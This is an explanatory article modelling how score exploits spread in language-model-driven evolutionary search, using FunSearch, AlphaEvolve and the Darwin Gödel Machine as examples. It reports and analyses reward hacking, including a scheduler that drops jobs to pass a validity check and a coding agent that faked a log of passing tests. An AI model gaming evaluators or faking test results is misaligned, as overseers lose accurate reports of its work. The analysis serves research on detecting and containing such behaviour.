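# How exploits spread in evolutionary search driven by language models

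## What is LLM-driven evolutionary search, and what counts as an exploit?

LLM-driven evolutionary search improves computer programs by repeatedly rewriting and testing them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, edits an existing program. An automatic test runs the edited program and scores it, and the programs that score well become the starting points for further edits. Google DeepMind introduced an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* to find larger solutions than were previously known to the cap set problem, an open question in combinatorics. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,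 one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs.

The search selects programs by their test scores, so if a program scores well by exploiting a gap in the test, the search builds on it as it would on a real improvement. How fast such programs multiply depends on how strongly the search favours them, how reliably their descendants keep the exploit, and how often the model produces it independently.

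### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a company wants a program that assigns 100 computing jobs to a few machines so that the whole batch finishes quickly. An engineer writes a simple first version, which finishes the batch in 200 seconds, and a test that computes a score by dividing 1,000 by the number of seconds. The first version scores 5. The test also checks that every job in the schedule is real and that none appears twice, but it doesn't check that all 100 are there.

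Novikov and colleagues describe a full turn of the search in six lines of pseudocode. It starts with the archive, the stored set of earlier programs, which most of the systems' own papers call a program database. The search code picks one program from the archive as the parent, usually favouring high scores. FunSearch, for instance, divides its archive into separate subpopulations called islands, picks an island, and then picks programs within it, favouring higher-scoring and shorter ones.

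The search code next writes a prompt. In AlphaEvolve, the prompt contains the parent's source code and scores, several other programs from the archive with their scores, and an instruction to propose an improvement. FunSearch uses a sparser prompt, which shows two earlier programs in ascending order of score, labelled versions 0 and 1, and ends with the opening line of a version 2 for the model to complete. Both systems show the model programs that have scored well so far so that it can write one that scores better.

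The model returns an edit. In AlphaEvolve, the edit is normally written as pairs of text blocks, one to find in the parent and one to replace it with, so the rest of the parent stays the same. The engineer marks which regions of the file the model may change, and all other code is frozen. Later systems, such as the one in *EvoRank* (2026), have adopted this convention.

The search code applies the edit and runs the evaluator, the automatic test, on the new program. The evaluator returns one or more numbers, where higher is better, and this score is the program's fitness. An evaluation may take seconds or, in AlphaEvolve, on the order of 100 hours of computing. Evaluators also vary in thoroughness. FunSearch's evaluator for the cap set problem returns the size of the proposed set as the score only after checking that the set satisfies the mathematical definition. The evaluator in the scheduling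 example is less strict.

Finally, the search code stores the new program with its score, and the program can then become a parent. A lineage is a chain of programs, each made by modifying the one before it. Some archives keep nearly everything, while others discard more. FunSearch drops programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output. It also periodically empties the worse half of its islands and refills each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a database that ranks its programs by score or diversity and deletes some of them once it is full.

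The model itself does not change during the search, although some related systems do adapt its weights to the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely at inference time, that is, while an already trained model is in use. Whatever such a search accumulates over the turns, good or bad, is in the text of the archived programs.

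On one turn of the scheduling example, the search might pick the engineer's first version and have the model rewrite the rule that orders the jobs. The batch now takes 180 seconds, and the new program enters the archive with a score of about 5.6. On a later turn, the model might add a line that drops every job with a long expected running time. The remaining ten jobs finish in 20 seconds, the evaluator confirms that they are real and not repeated, and the program enters the archive with a score of 50. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and passed a validity check with the same gap.

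### Programs that evolve and agents that evolve

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve recur in this literature, and all three evolve programs that solve a task. FunSearch evolves a single short function inside a fixed skeleton and needed about a million samples from its model for its published results. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of the AlphaEvolve approach, and outside researchers use it for much of their work on the method.

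The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), applies the loop to coding agents. An agent here is a language model together with the code that gives it tools, instructions and a way of working. The model stays fixed, and only the surrounding code changes. The search started from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. On each turn, a chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts benchmark tasks to get a score. After 80 turns, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, against 20 per cent for the first agent. The archive keeps every agent that compiles and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

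The boundary between the two kinds is not strict, and *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system that evolves task-solving components alongside the agents that write them. But the difference matters for exploits. In program search, a parent program such as a scheduler that drops jobs can influence the model's edits only by appearing in the prompt. In the DGM, the parent's code does the rewriting, so a flaw in how an agent checks its own work can affect both its score and its offspring. Sakana AI, which developed the DGM with a university laboratory, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system once produced a fake log of passing unit tests and later treated it as genuine.

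Fitness also matters more in the DGM, because Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties people care about, such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In their experiments, agents cannot rewrite the code that maintains the archive and chooses the parents, so an agent can gain more offspring only through its score and the selection rule.

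### What makes a feature an exploit

An exploit is a feature of a program or agent that raises its measured score without doing the intended task better. In the example, it is the line that drops long jobs. We define an exploit as a feature because one program can contain both an exploit and an honest improvement. A scheduler might drop one job but also order the other 99 better than any rival program. A search that deleted the whole program would lose the better ordering along with the exploit.

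Whether a feature is an exploit depends on the evaluator. If the engineer adds a check that all 100 jobs appear, the line that drops jobs becomes an ordinary bug that does not raise the score. Whether it is an exploit also depends on the intended task, and people often do not know in advance exactly what they intend. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The participants seldom ran just one experiment on a problem. They ran a trial, saw that the result was not what they had meant, and changed the specification. One frequent failure pattern the study lists is reward hacking, in which a system maximises its evaluation function without useful progress towards the goal.

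A program can exploit an evaluator without modifying it. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but one participant told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it, so the intact evaluation code measured the wrong thing. The scheduler that drops jobs also exploits the evaluator through the output it returns.

A lucky score differs from an exploit because no feature of the program produced it. Some evaluators draw a random workload for each test, so a mediocre scheduler may get an easy one and score higher than it deserves. That score can lead to a few extra offspring, but an offspring with the same code would be tested on a new random workload, so it wouldn't inherit the advantage.

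### How an exploit spreads without intent

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population differ in their traits, some of those traits affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. The conditions don't require living things, and the search loop meets all three.

| Condition | Part of the loop | In the scheduling example |
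|---|---|---|
| Variation | The model's edits | One edit reorders the jobs, another drops most of them |
| Inheritance | Each new program starts as its parent's text | The line that drops jobs stays unless an edit removes it |
| Differences in reproduction | The choice of parents, and deletion from the archive where that happens | A program that scores 50 becomes a parent more often than one that scores 5 |

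*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve in much the same terms, with the model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the "fitness function". The word "fitness" can mislead, because biologists usually measure an organism's fitness by the offspring it leaves. In program search, fitness is the evaluator's score, which affects a program's number of offspring only through the rule the search uses to pick parents. If that rule ignored the score, a program with ten times the fitness of its rivals would have no more offspring than they do. The selection rule therefore determines how much reproductive advantage an exploit gains from its score.

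The scheduler that drops jobs spreads because the search code keeps selecting it, although neither it nor its offspring contains an instruction to copy itself. The search code finds its score of 50 in the archive and picks it again. The model then receives the program as a strong example to improve on, and may tighten the ordering of the ten remaining jobs without touching the line that removed the other 90. The offspring scores 52 and joins its parent in the archive.

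Intent could still affect how exploits arise and how often. A capable model might write the offending line because it noticed the missing check while reasoning, or it might write the same line by mistake, thinking the long jobs were optional. Once the line is in the archive, the search treats both cases alike because the code and the score are the same. So the spread of an exploit is not, by itself, evidence that any model or agent was trying to cheat.

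### Selection, inheritance and repeated invention

Suppose that after many turns the archive holds 100 schedulers and 40 of them drop jobs. That number fits several quite different histories.

In one, the model came up with the idea only once, early in the run. Programs with the line scored far above the rest, so the search chose them as parents far more often. Their offspring kept the line, and all 40 descend from one ancestor. Barring luck, it took both selection and inheritance to build up such a family from a single rare program. If the offspring had always lost the line, the search would still have favoured parents that had it, but they would have produced only schedulers without it.

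In another possible history, the model tends to suggest dropping long jobs when the prompt asks for a faster schedule. None of the 40 programs has a parent with the exploit, and the model invented it separately each time. The count could have been about the same if the search had chosen parents at random.

Inheritance can also sustain a high count without selection. Suppose the engineer started the run from five programs, two of which already dropped jobs through an oversight. If the search ignores scores when picking parents and offspring resemble their parents, the share of programs that drop jobs will stay around two in five, drifting up or down by chance.

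Three quantities distinguish these causes and are used to calculate how an exploit spreads. The reproductive advantage (w) is how many times more often an exploiting entry becomes a parent than an honest one. The retention rate (q) is the probability that the offspring of an exploiting parent still has the exploit, and the invention rate (μ) is the probability that the offspring of an honest parent acquires it. A researcher can estimate all three from an archive that records parentage if someone has also checked which programs contain the exploit, but can't estimate any of them from a count of exploiting programs alone.

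Running a model without evolution gives a partial check on how often it invents exploits. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares evolutionary search with 8,000 programs per task that a model wrote from the task description alone, with no history or archive. Any exploit in such a sample must be an invention, because the programs have no parents to inherit it from. However, the frequency of exploits in the sample is only a rough guide to μ, because a model editing an honest parent sees code and scores that a model starting from scratch does not.

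Parentage records can also make a copied exploit look like a new invention. An AlphaEvolve prompt includes other programs from the archive besides the parent, and one of these may contain the exploit. If the model copies the exploit from that program, the record can show a parent without the exploit and a child with it.

The share of exploiting programs also depends on what the archive keeps. If the search deletes weak entries, honest schedulers disappear and the share of exploiting ones rises, even if the exploiting schedulers have stopped reproducing. An archive that keeps everything has the opposite bias. If it holds 100 honest programs from the early turns and the next 50 all drop jobs, exploiting programs make up only a third of the archive, even though the search now produces nothing else.

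## How can the spread of an exploit be calculated?

A short formula uses the reproductive advantage, the retention rate and the invention rate to calculate the expected share of exploiting programs in the next generation. The formula comes from a simple model built for this explanation, and the numbers in its worked examples are invented.

In the model, the archive holds a fixed number of programs, each with or without a particular exploit. In every generation, the search picks parents from the archive, the language model writes one offspring for each pick, and the offspring replace the whole archive. The share of programs with the exploit is x. As before, w is the reproductive advantage, q the retention rate and μ the invention rate.

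### The share in the next generation

The choice of parents works like a lottery in which each honest program holds one ticket and each exploiting program holds w tickets. Exploiting programs therefore hold w·x out of every w·x + 1 − x tickets. A fraction q of their offspring keep the exploit, and a fraction μ of the honest programs' offspring gain it, so the next share, x′, is

x′ = (q·w·x + μ(1 − x)) / (w·x + 1 − x)

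Suppose one scheduler in an archive of 40 drops jobs, so x is 2.5 per cent. Let w be 4, q be 0.9 and μ be zero. The exploiting program holds 4 of the 43 tickets, so it supplies 9.3 per cent of the parents on average. Nine in ten of its offspring keep the exploit, so the exploit's share of the next generation is 8.4 per cent. Feeding each result back into the formula gives 24, 50 and 72 per cent for the three generations after that.

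After that the growth slows, because exploiting programs increasingly compete with one another to be parents. The share levels off where x′ equals x. With no invention, that happens at (qw − 1)/(w − 1), or 87 per cent here. The exploit never fills the archive because a tenth of exploiting programs' offspring lose it in every generation. Stronger selection would raise the limit only slightly, because the share could not exceed q, which is 90 per cent, even if the search picked only exploiting parents.

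Retention matters much more. If q falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the exploit's share drops from 2.5 per cent to 1.9, then 1.4, then 1.1, and the exploit dies out even though the search still picks programs that carry it four times as often as honest ones. If the model also reinvents the exploit in one in 20 offspring of honest programs, so that μ is 0.05, the share settles near 9 per cent and stays there for the rest of the run.

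Repeated invention keeps the exploit at 9 per cent, but at any moment about five in eight exploiting programs inherited it from their parent, and the rest acquired it anew. Each invention starts a small family that dwindles over a few generations, and new families keep replacing the old ones. The exploit would vanish if the inventions stopped, but a researcher who saw many exploiting parents with exploiting offspring could easily conclude that it was spreading by descent.

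Inheritance has an effect only to the extent that q exceeds μ. If the two are equal, an exploiting parent is no more likely than an honest one to produce exploiting offspring, and the formula gives a share of μ for any w.

### The growth threshold

While an exploit is rare, the denominator of the formula is close to 1 because honest programs hold nearly all the tickets. Without invention, the exploit's share then changes by a factor of about qw in each generation. The share grows if qw is above the growth threshold of 1 and shrinks if it is below. An exploit with an advantage of 4 can grow even if almost three-quarters of its carriers' offspring lose it. With an advantage of 1.1, it needs a retention rate above about 91 per cent.

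The same product appears in older work on genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of symbols by random mutation and crossover, the recombination of two parents. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, multiply the growth due to selection by the probability that a useful piece of a string survives mutation and crossover. They apply the product to Genitor, which adds one individual at a time and deletes the worst. In one setting, Genitor's selection multiplies the best type by about 7.4 in the time it takes to produce a full population's worth of offspring. At that rate, a piece of string can spread even if mutation and crossover destroy 86 per cent of its copies, so deleting the weakest entries can make up for very poor inheritance.

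The growth threshold is closely related to the error threshold in biology. Manfred Eigen analysed a system of replicating molecules in 1971 and found a critical mutation rate above which copying errors remove the fittest sequence faster than selection can multiply it. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces the idea to two types. It defines a type's replacement rate as its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that remain that type. The fitter type persists only if its replacement rate is higher than the other type's. For an exploit competing with the honest program, which has a replacement rate of 1, this condition is qw > 1.

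The ceiling on an exploit's share falls gradually as the threshold nears, so crossing the threshold does not make the exploit collapse from a high share. Bull and colleagues compare the approach to an error threshold to a descent from mountains to plains. In the scheduling model, with w at 4, the ceiling is 87 per cent when q is 0.9, 33 per cent when q is 0.5, 7 per cent when q is 0.3 and zero when q is 0.25.

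Eigen's threshold applies to one exact sequence, but an exploit is a single feature of a longer text, so it can be much easier to retain. According to *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection* (2015), a genetic algorithm should work best when the best string leaves slightly more than one exact copy of itself per generation on average. That requires the best fitness, multiplied by the chance of copying the string exactly, to exceed the mean fitness. For a string of 100 symbols with a 1 per cent chance of error at each, and no crossover, the chance of an exact copy is 37 per cent, so the best string would have to score 2.7 times the mean. By contrast, the language model can rewrite the rest of a job-dropping scheduler, and the offspring still counts as exploiting as long as it drops jobs. So q can be close to 1 even in a run where no offspring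 is an exact copy of its parent.

Invention also makes the threshold less sharp. When Bull and colleagues let the less fit type mutate back into the fitter one, the fitter type never disappears and there is no longer a strict error threshold. Invention, represented by μ, has the same effect in the model of the archive. When μ is small, the threshold still matters a great deal in practice. If μ is 0.001 and w is 4, an exploit with a retention rate of 0.2 stays below half a per cent, while one with a retention rate of 0.9 reaches 87 per cent.

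Two exploits may also compete. Suppose one raises the score enough that w is 6, but it depends on a fragile trick that only 40 per cent of offspring keep. For the other, w is only 3, but 95 per cent of offspring keep it. Their growth factors are 2.4 and 2.85, so the exploit with the smaller advantage becomes more common in the long run. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates it with two fitness peaks. A population on the tall, narrow peak keeps losing offspring to the low ground around it, unlike a population on the lower, broader peak. The highest-scoring exploit in an archive therefore need not be the one that becomes common.

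The model also treats w and q as constants, but they may change during a run. For example, the advantage of dropping jobs may shrink if honest schedulers improve. Harris analyses a population in which every new program can differ from its parent in how well it reproduces, and shows that a lineage's long-run growth depends on a geometric mean over the generations. If an exploit's share alternately triples and falls to 0.3 of its previous size, its arithmetic mean growth factor is 1.65, but it loses a tenth of its share every two generations because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

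### Separating selection from transmission

The recursion predicts the next share from assumed rates. A researcher with a finished archive has the opposite problem, because the shares are on record and the causes are not. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides any observed change into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring. For the share of an exploit, it reads

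change in x = Cov(v, z) + E(v·Δz)

Here z is 1 for a program with the exploit and 0 for one without it, and v is the program's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance Cov(v, z) is positive if programs with the exploit have more offspring on average than those without it. Δz is the average z of a program's offspring minus the program's own z. E is an average over all the parents, and the factor v gives more weight to those with more offspring.

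In the first step of the example, the share rose from 2.5 to 8.4 per cent. Selection alone would have raised it by 6.8 percentage points, to 9.3 per cent, which is the exploiting program's share of the lottery tickets. Imperfect transmission lowered it by 0.9 points, because a tenth of the exploiting program's offspring lost the exploit. The changes in the later steps divide between selection and transmission as follows.

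| Generation | Share at start (%) | Selection (points) | Transmission (points) | Share in next generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +6.8 | −0.9 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | +18.4 | −2.7 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 24.1 | +31.8 | −5.6 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 50.3 | +29.9 | −8.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 72.2 | +19.0 | −9.1 | 82.1 |
| 6 | 82.1 | +12.7 | −9.5 | 85.3 |

At the ceiling, the exploit's share stays constant because selection adds 9.6 points in every generation and transmission removes the same amount. Both amounts are larger, at about 20 points per generation, in the example where repeated invention holds the exploit near 9 per cent.

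Price's equation holds for any archive with complete parentage records, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it is a mathematical identity and can't by itself predict how a population will change. Predicting generation 10 from the two terms computed for generation 3 would require assumptions about w, q and μ in the generations between.

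The transmission term also combines losses of the exploit, which lower it, with gains, which raise it. If ten offspring of exploiting parents lost the exploit and ten offspring of honest parents gained it, the term would be zero. To find q and μ, the researcher has to count the losses and gains separately. Harris makes a related distinction, using a separate "immigration term" for programs that have a trait their parents lacked.

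The selection term measures an association, so it can't show that the exploit caused the extra offspring. If the only scheduler that drops jobs also has the best rule for ordering them, both features will have a positive covariance with offspring number. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to study a similar effect in language models, tracking traits that undergo selection during training even though the reward does not explicitly target them. An exploit raises the score, so it is not a hitchhiker in this sense, but harmless features of the same program can spread with it.

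### Why the heritability of scores is not retention

Plant and animal breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how a trait such as milk yield will respond to selection:

response = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* explains that S is the same quantity as the covariance term in the Price equation. The heritability, h², can be read as the slope of a line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parents'. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more than the herd's average and h² is 0.3, breeders expect the next generation to give 3 litres more than that average.

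Someone with an archive of scored programs can estimate a slope of this kind by plotting each offspring's score against its parent's. The slope does not measure how reliably exploits pass from parent to offspring, and the two can differ completely. For example, if all 40 schedulers in an archive drop jobs and every offspring does the same, q is 1. But if the remaining differences in score come only from the random workloads in the test, a parent's score will be uncorrelated with its offspring's, and the heritability will be zero.

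The heritability of scores can also be much higher than the retention rate, q. In another archive, honest schedulers might score anywhere from 5 to 50 because of their ordering rules, which offspring copy closely. A few programs also have an exploit worth 2 points, and half of all edits remove it. The slope for scores will be close to 1 although q is only 0.5, because heritability depends on every source of variation in the archive and q concerns only the exploit.

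Applying the breeder's equation to the exploit itself, scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, solves only part of the problem. The slope is then q − μ, or 0.9 in the worked example. In the first generation, the equation predicts a rise of 6.1 points, slightly more than the true 5.9. At the ceiling, it predicts a further rise of 8.7 points, but the true change is zero. These errors arise because the equation assumes the average would stay the same without selection. If a tenth of offspring lose the exploit, it would decline without selection, and the more common it is, the more programs lose it in each generation.

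### Takeover time

In research on genetic algorithms, the time a favoured program would need to fill an archive if offspring were perfect copies is called the takeover time. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that started with one best individual consists entirely of its copies. Goldberg and Deb, who introduced the idea, count only until all but one of the individuals are copies of the best.

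They calculate it for several selection rules, including tournaments. In a tournament of size s, the search draws s programs at random and makes the highest scorer a parent. A program of a lower-scoring type can become a parent only if all s draws pick that type. If Q is the share of such programs, it becomes Q to the power s in the next generation, then Q to the power s², and so on. Starting from one best program in an archive of n, and running until only one other program is left, takes approximately

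takeover time = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 40 programs and tournaments of two, the answer is about 7 generations. The best program's share goes from 2.5 per cent to 4.9, 9.6, 18, 33, 56, 80 and 96 per cent. Tournaments of four would halve the time. An archive ten times as large would add only four generations, because the favoured type multiplies by a roughly constant factor for most of the way.

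Under tournament selection, an exploit's reproductive advantage grows as it spreads, because its rivals become more likely to be drawn against a better program. In tournaments of two, the best program becomes a parent twice as often as any other while its type is rare, and three times as often once its type makes up half the archive. This growing advantage also raises the ceiling. With a retention rate of 0.9, an exploit that always wins its tournaments levels off at 89 per cent of the archive, compared with 80 per cent for one with a fixed advantage of 2.

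The selection rule can greatly change how long an exploit takes to spread. Goldberg and Deb find that under ranking and tournament selection, the best program fills a population of n programs in a number of generations that grows with ln n. Selection in proportion to raw scores takes on the order of n ln n generations when the scores are spread smoothly between the worst and the best, because the best program has only a tiny advantage over its close rivals. A job-dropping scheduler that scores 50 when everything else scores 5 has no close rivals, so it would spread quickly under either kind of rule.

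Takeover time leaves out mutation, so it cannot be used to predict whether or when an exploit will fill a real archive. If q is below 1, the exploit stops spreading at its ceiling, and if qw is below 1, it never starts to spread. Takeover time is most useful for comparing selection rules. It also shows how few generations may pass between when a well-retained exploit first appears and when hardly any honest programs are left to select.

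### An archive that deletes nothing

Some archives, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, add one entry at a time and never delete any. The growth threshold is the same in these archives, but the exploit spreads more slowly because every old honest program still counts toward the total and can still become a parent.

Suppose the archive holds N programs, E of which have the exploit, and assume again that the exploit is never reinvented. While the exploit is rare, the next parent has it with probability about wE/N, and the new program has it with probability about qwE/N. When the archive grows by 1 per cent, E therefore grows by qw per cent. This means that E grows as N to the power qw, and the exploit's share, E/N, varies as N to the power qw − 1.

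With qw at 1.8, each doubling of the archive multiplies the exploit's share by 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Each doubling takes twice as many new programs as the one before. Suppose 2 programs in an archive of 1,000 have the exploit. If the archive keeps everything, raising that share tenfold, to 2 per cent, takes about 16,800 new programs. It would take about 3,900, or roughly four generations, if each generation of 1,000 replaced the last.

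An exploit that appears early has a large advantage. Suppose a run ends with 1,280 programs, with w at 2 and q at 0.9. If an exploit first appears in the 10th program, the archive has yet to double seven times, and the exploit will end up in nearly 60 per cent of it if it follows the average course. If the exploit first appears in the 640th program, the archive will double only once more, and the exploit will end up in only three or four programs.

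Mathematicians study processes like this as Pólya urns. An urn contains balls of different colours, and each drawn ball goes back with new balls whose colours depend on its own. The archive matches an urn in which an exploiting ball is w times as likely to be drawn as an honest one. When μ is zero, honest balls never add exploiting ones, so the urn is of the type called triangular. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) proves that the number of balls of each colour in such an urn eventually grows as a power of the number of draws, sometimes with a logarithmic correction. *Strong laws for balanced triangular urns* (2008) gives a similar law for urns that add the same number of balls at every draw.

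The share of an exploit above the growth threshold eventually stops growing exponentially and, by Janson's theorem, approaches (qw − 1)/(w − 1), the same limit as in an archive that replaces its programs. Below the threshold, the share shrinks slowly. When qw is 0.8, doubling the archive reduces the share by only 13 per cent, and the number of exploiting programs keeps rising. An exploit that would soon die out in an archive with replacement can therefore remain available as a parent indefinitely in one that keeps every program.

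### Losing a single copy by chance

All these formulas describe averages, but an exploit usually starts in a single program, and whether it survives depends heavily on luck. In the earlier archive of 40, where each generation replaces the last, suppose w is 2 and q is 0.9. The one exploiting program holds 2 of the 41 tickets, so each new program has a 4.4 per cent chance of inheriting the exploit. There is a 17 per cent chance that none of the 40 new programs inherits it, in which case the exploit is gone after one generation even though qw is 1.8.

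It may also survive the first generation in one or two copies and disappear later. In 1922, the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how to calculate the total risk for a new mutation. As *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts, he saw that the carriers of a very rare mutation can be studied in isolation from the rest of the population. Let p be the probability that a single copy's line eventually dies out. That happens only if the line of every one of its offspring also dies out. If the number of exploiting offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events, with a mean of qw, then

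p = e^(−qw(1 − p))

Equations of this type seldom have a neat solution, but *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* notes that they are easy to solve numerically. When qw is 1.8, p, the chance that a single copy dies out, is about 27 per cent. Most of that risk comes early, with a cumulative chance of 17 per cent after one generation, 22 after two and 25 after three. Two independent copies would both die out only 7 per cent of the time. In the original example, where qw is 3.6, a single copy dies out about 3 per cent of the time.

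Population geneticists often approximate the survival probability of a new mutation with a small advantage s as 2s. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* points out that the derivation assumes s is far below one half. At qw = 1.05, s is 0.05 and the approximation gives a survival probability of 10 per cent, close to the true value of 9.4 per cent. At qw = 1.8, it would give an impossible value of 160 per cent.

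The calculation also treats the copies as independent. According to *The Branching Process*, this assumption fails in small populations. In an archive of 40, ten exploiting programs already compete for parent slots, so their families no longer grow independently. But by that stage, an exploit with qw at 1.8 is unlikely to disappear by chance. Chance matters more for an exploit close to the growth threshold, and chance alone changes the share of a feature that all offspring keep and that gives no advantage. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, compare how strong this random drift is under proportional, ranking and tournament selection.

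An archive that deletes nothing can't lose the exploit, but bad luck can delay its spread. If one exploiting program enters such an archive and qw is 1.8, the chance that the program still has no exploiting offspring is about 29 per cent when the archive has doubled in size and 8 per cent when the archive has quadrupled.

In either kind of archive, losing the exploit early matters less if the language model can reinvent it. With μ at 0.01 and 40 new programs per generation, the model would do so about once every two or three generations. At qw = 1.8, nearly three in four of those inventions would start a lasting lineage, so a run that lost its first exploiting program would probably produce one with lasting descendants within a few generations.

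## How strongly do existing selection rules favour a high-scoring exploit?

We can calculate the reproductive advantage, w, that a selection rule gives an exploit from the rule's formula alone. Suppose the honest entries in an archive score 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one exploiting entry scores 0.9. Depending on the rule, the exploiting entry becomes a parent 8 times as often as an honest one, 400 times as often, or every time. These figures are calculated from published formulas, not measured in recorded runs.

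### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) as roughly proportional to an agent's score, but the formula in their appendix is steeper than that. Each agent has the weight

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its benchmark score and n is the number of its working children, meaning offspring that can still edit code. The search draws parents at random in proportion to these weights. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at a score of 0.5. It equals 0.119 for a score of 0.3 and 0.982 for a score of 0.9, so w is 8.2 between two agents without children. Strict proportionality to the score would give 3.

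With w at 8.2, an exploit can grow even if only one in eight offspring keeps it. Runs are short, and 80 turns leave an archive of around 40 agents, because only about half of the agents that the DGM generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. But an exploit can spread quickly. If it first appears in the tenth agent, and the other nine score 0.3 and have no children, the exploiting agent has a 48 per cent chance of being selected in the next draw.

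An exploit's advantage, w, depends on the honest agents' scores as well as on how much the exploit adds. An exploit that adds 0.1 has a w of 2.5 if it raises an agent's score from 0.2 to 0.3, 1.5 from 0.5 to 0.6, and only 1.03 from 0.8 to 0.9. Once the honest agents score 0.5, the score the DGM's best agent reached on SWE-bench, no exploit can have an advantage above 2 over a rival with equally many children. It would then need a retention rate above one half to grow. The same exploit could therefore spread early in a run and stall later because its honest rivals have improved.

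Luck also affects the selection weights. A score from 60 tasks is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, and an honest agent that scores 0.36 instead of 0.3 by chance becomes a parent 1.7 times as often. A weak exploit may affect the choice of parents no more than this noise does, although an agent's offspring can inherit the exploit's advantage.

The second factor in the formula lowers an agent's weight as it gains working children. Against a childless honest agent, an exploiting agent has a w of 4.1 with one working child and 2.1 with three. With eight, w is 0.9, so the search is more likely to select the honest agent. Honest agents' weights also fall as they gain children. If the two enter the archive together and about the same fraction of their offspring work, w settles near 2.9, the square root of 8.2. The exploiting agent's lead in children then grows just fast enough to keep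 w constant.

This discount restrains individual agents much more than the exploit itself. Suppose an exploiting agent has seven working children, and six of them keep the exploit and score 0.9. The parent is hardly more likely to reproduce than a childless honest agent, but each of the six starts with no children and a w of 8.2. The parent and these six together have about 50 times the weight of one childless honest agent, up from 8.2 times when the exploit first appeared. The discount would slow an exploit substantially only if few offspring kept it.

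The formula applies only to agents that score below 1, because Zhang and colleagues exclude perfect scorers from the choice of parents. An exploit that fakes every test therefore has a w of zero and leaves no offspring. An exploit that fakes 59 of 60 tests scores 0.983 and has a w of 8.3.

The exclusion probably has a practical purpose unrelated to exploits. Before each modification, a separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. An agent with a perfect score has no such log. The rule excludes any agent with a perfect score, whether or not it cheated, unlike a rule that excludes programs a reviewer has flagged.

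### A moving midpoint in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends the DGM so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. Its rule for choosing parents keeps the sigmoid and the discount for children, but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three highest scores in the archive, so that selection adapts as the agents improve. It also makes every agent eligible, including those with a perfect score.

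The moving midpoint makes an exploit's advantage grow as the exploit spreads. With one agent at 0.9 and the rest at 0.3, the top three average 0.5 and w is 8.2, the same as in the DGM. A second exploiting agent at 0.9 raises the midpoint to 0.7 and w to 49, and a third raises them to 0.9 and 202. The honest agents are then near the bottom of the curve, where each 0.1 of score changes the weight by a factor of almost 2.7. With three exploiting agents and honest agents at 0.5, w is 28, compared with about 2 in the DGM. Three agents with perfect scores would have a w of about 550 over honest agents at 0.3, whereas the DGM would never select such perfect-scoring agents.

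Staged testing can widen the gap further. In the coding experiments, an agent first takes ten tasks and goes on to another 50 only if it solves more than 40 per cent of the first ten. If it stops there, the other 50 count as failures. An honest agent that solves three of the ten therefore scores 0.05 instead of 0.3, which raises the first exploiting agent's advantage over a group of such agents from 8.2 to 18.

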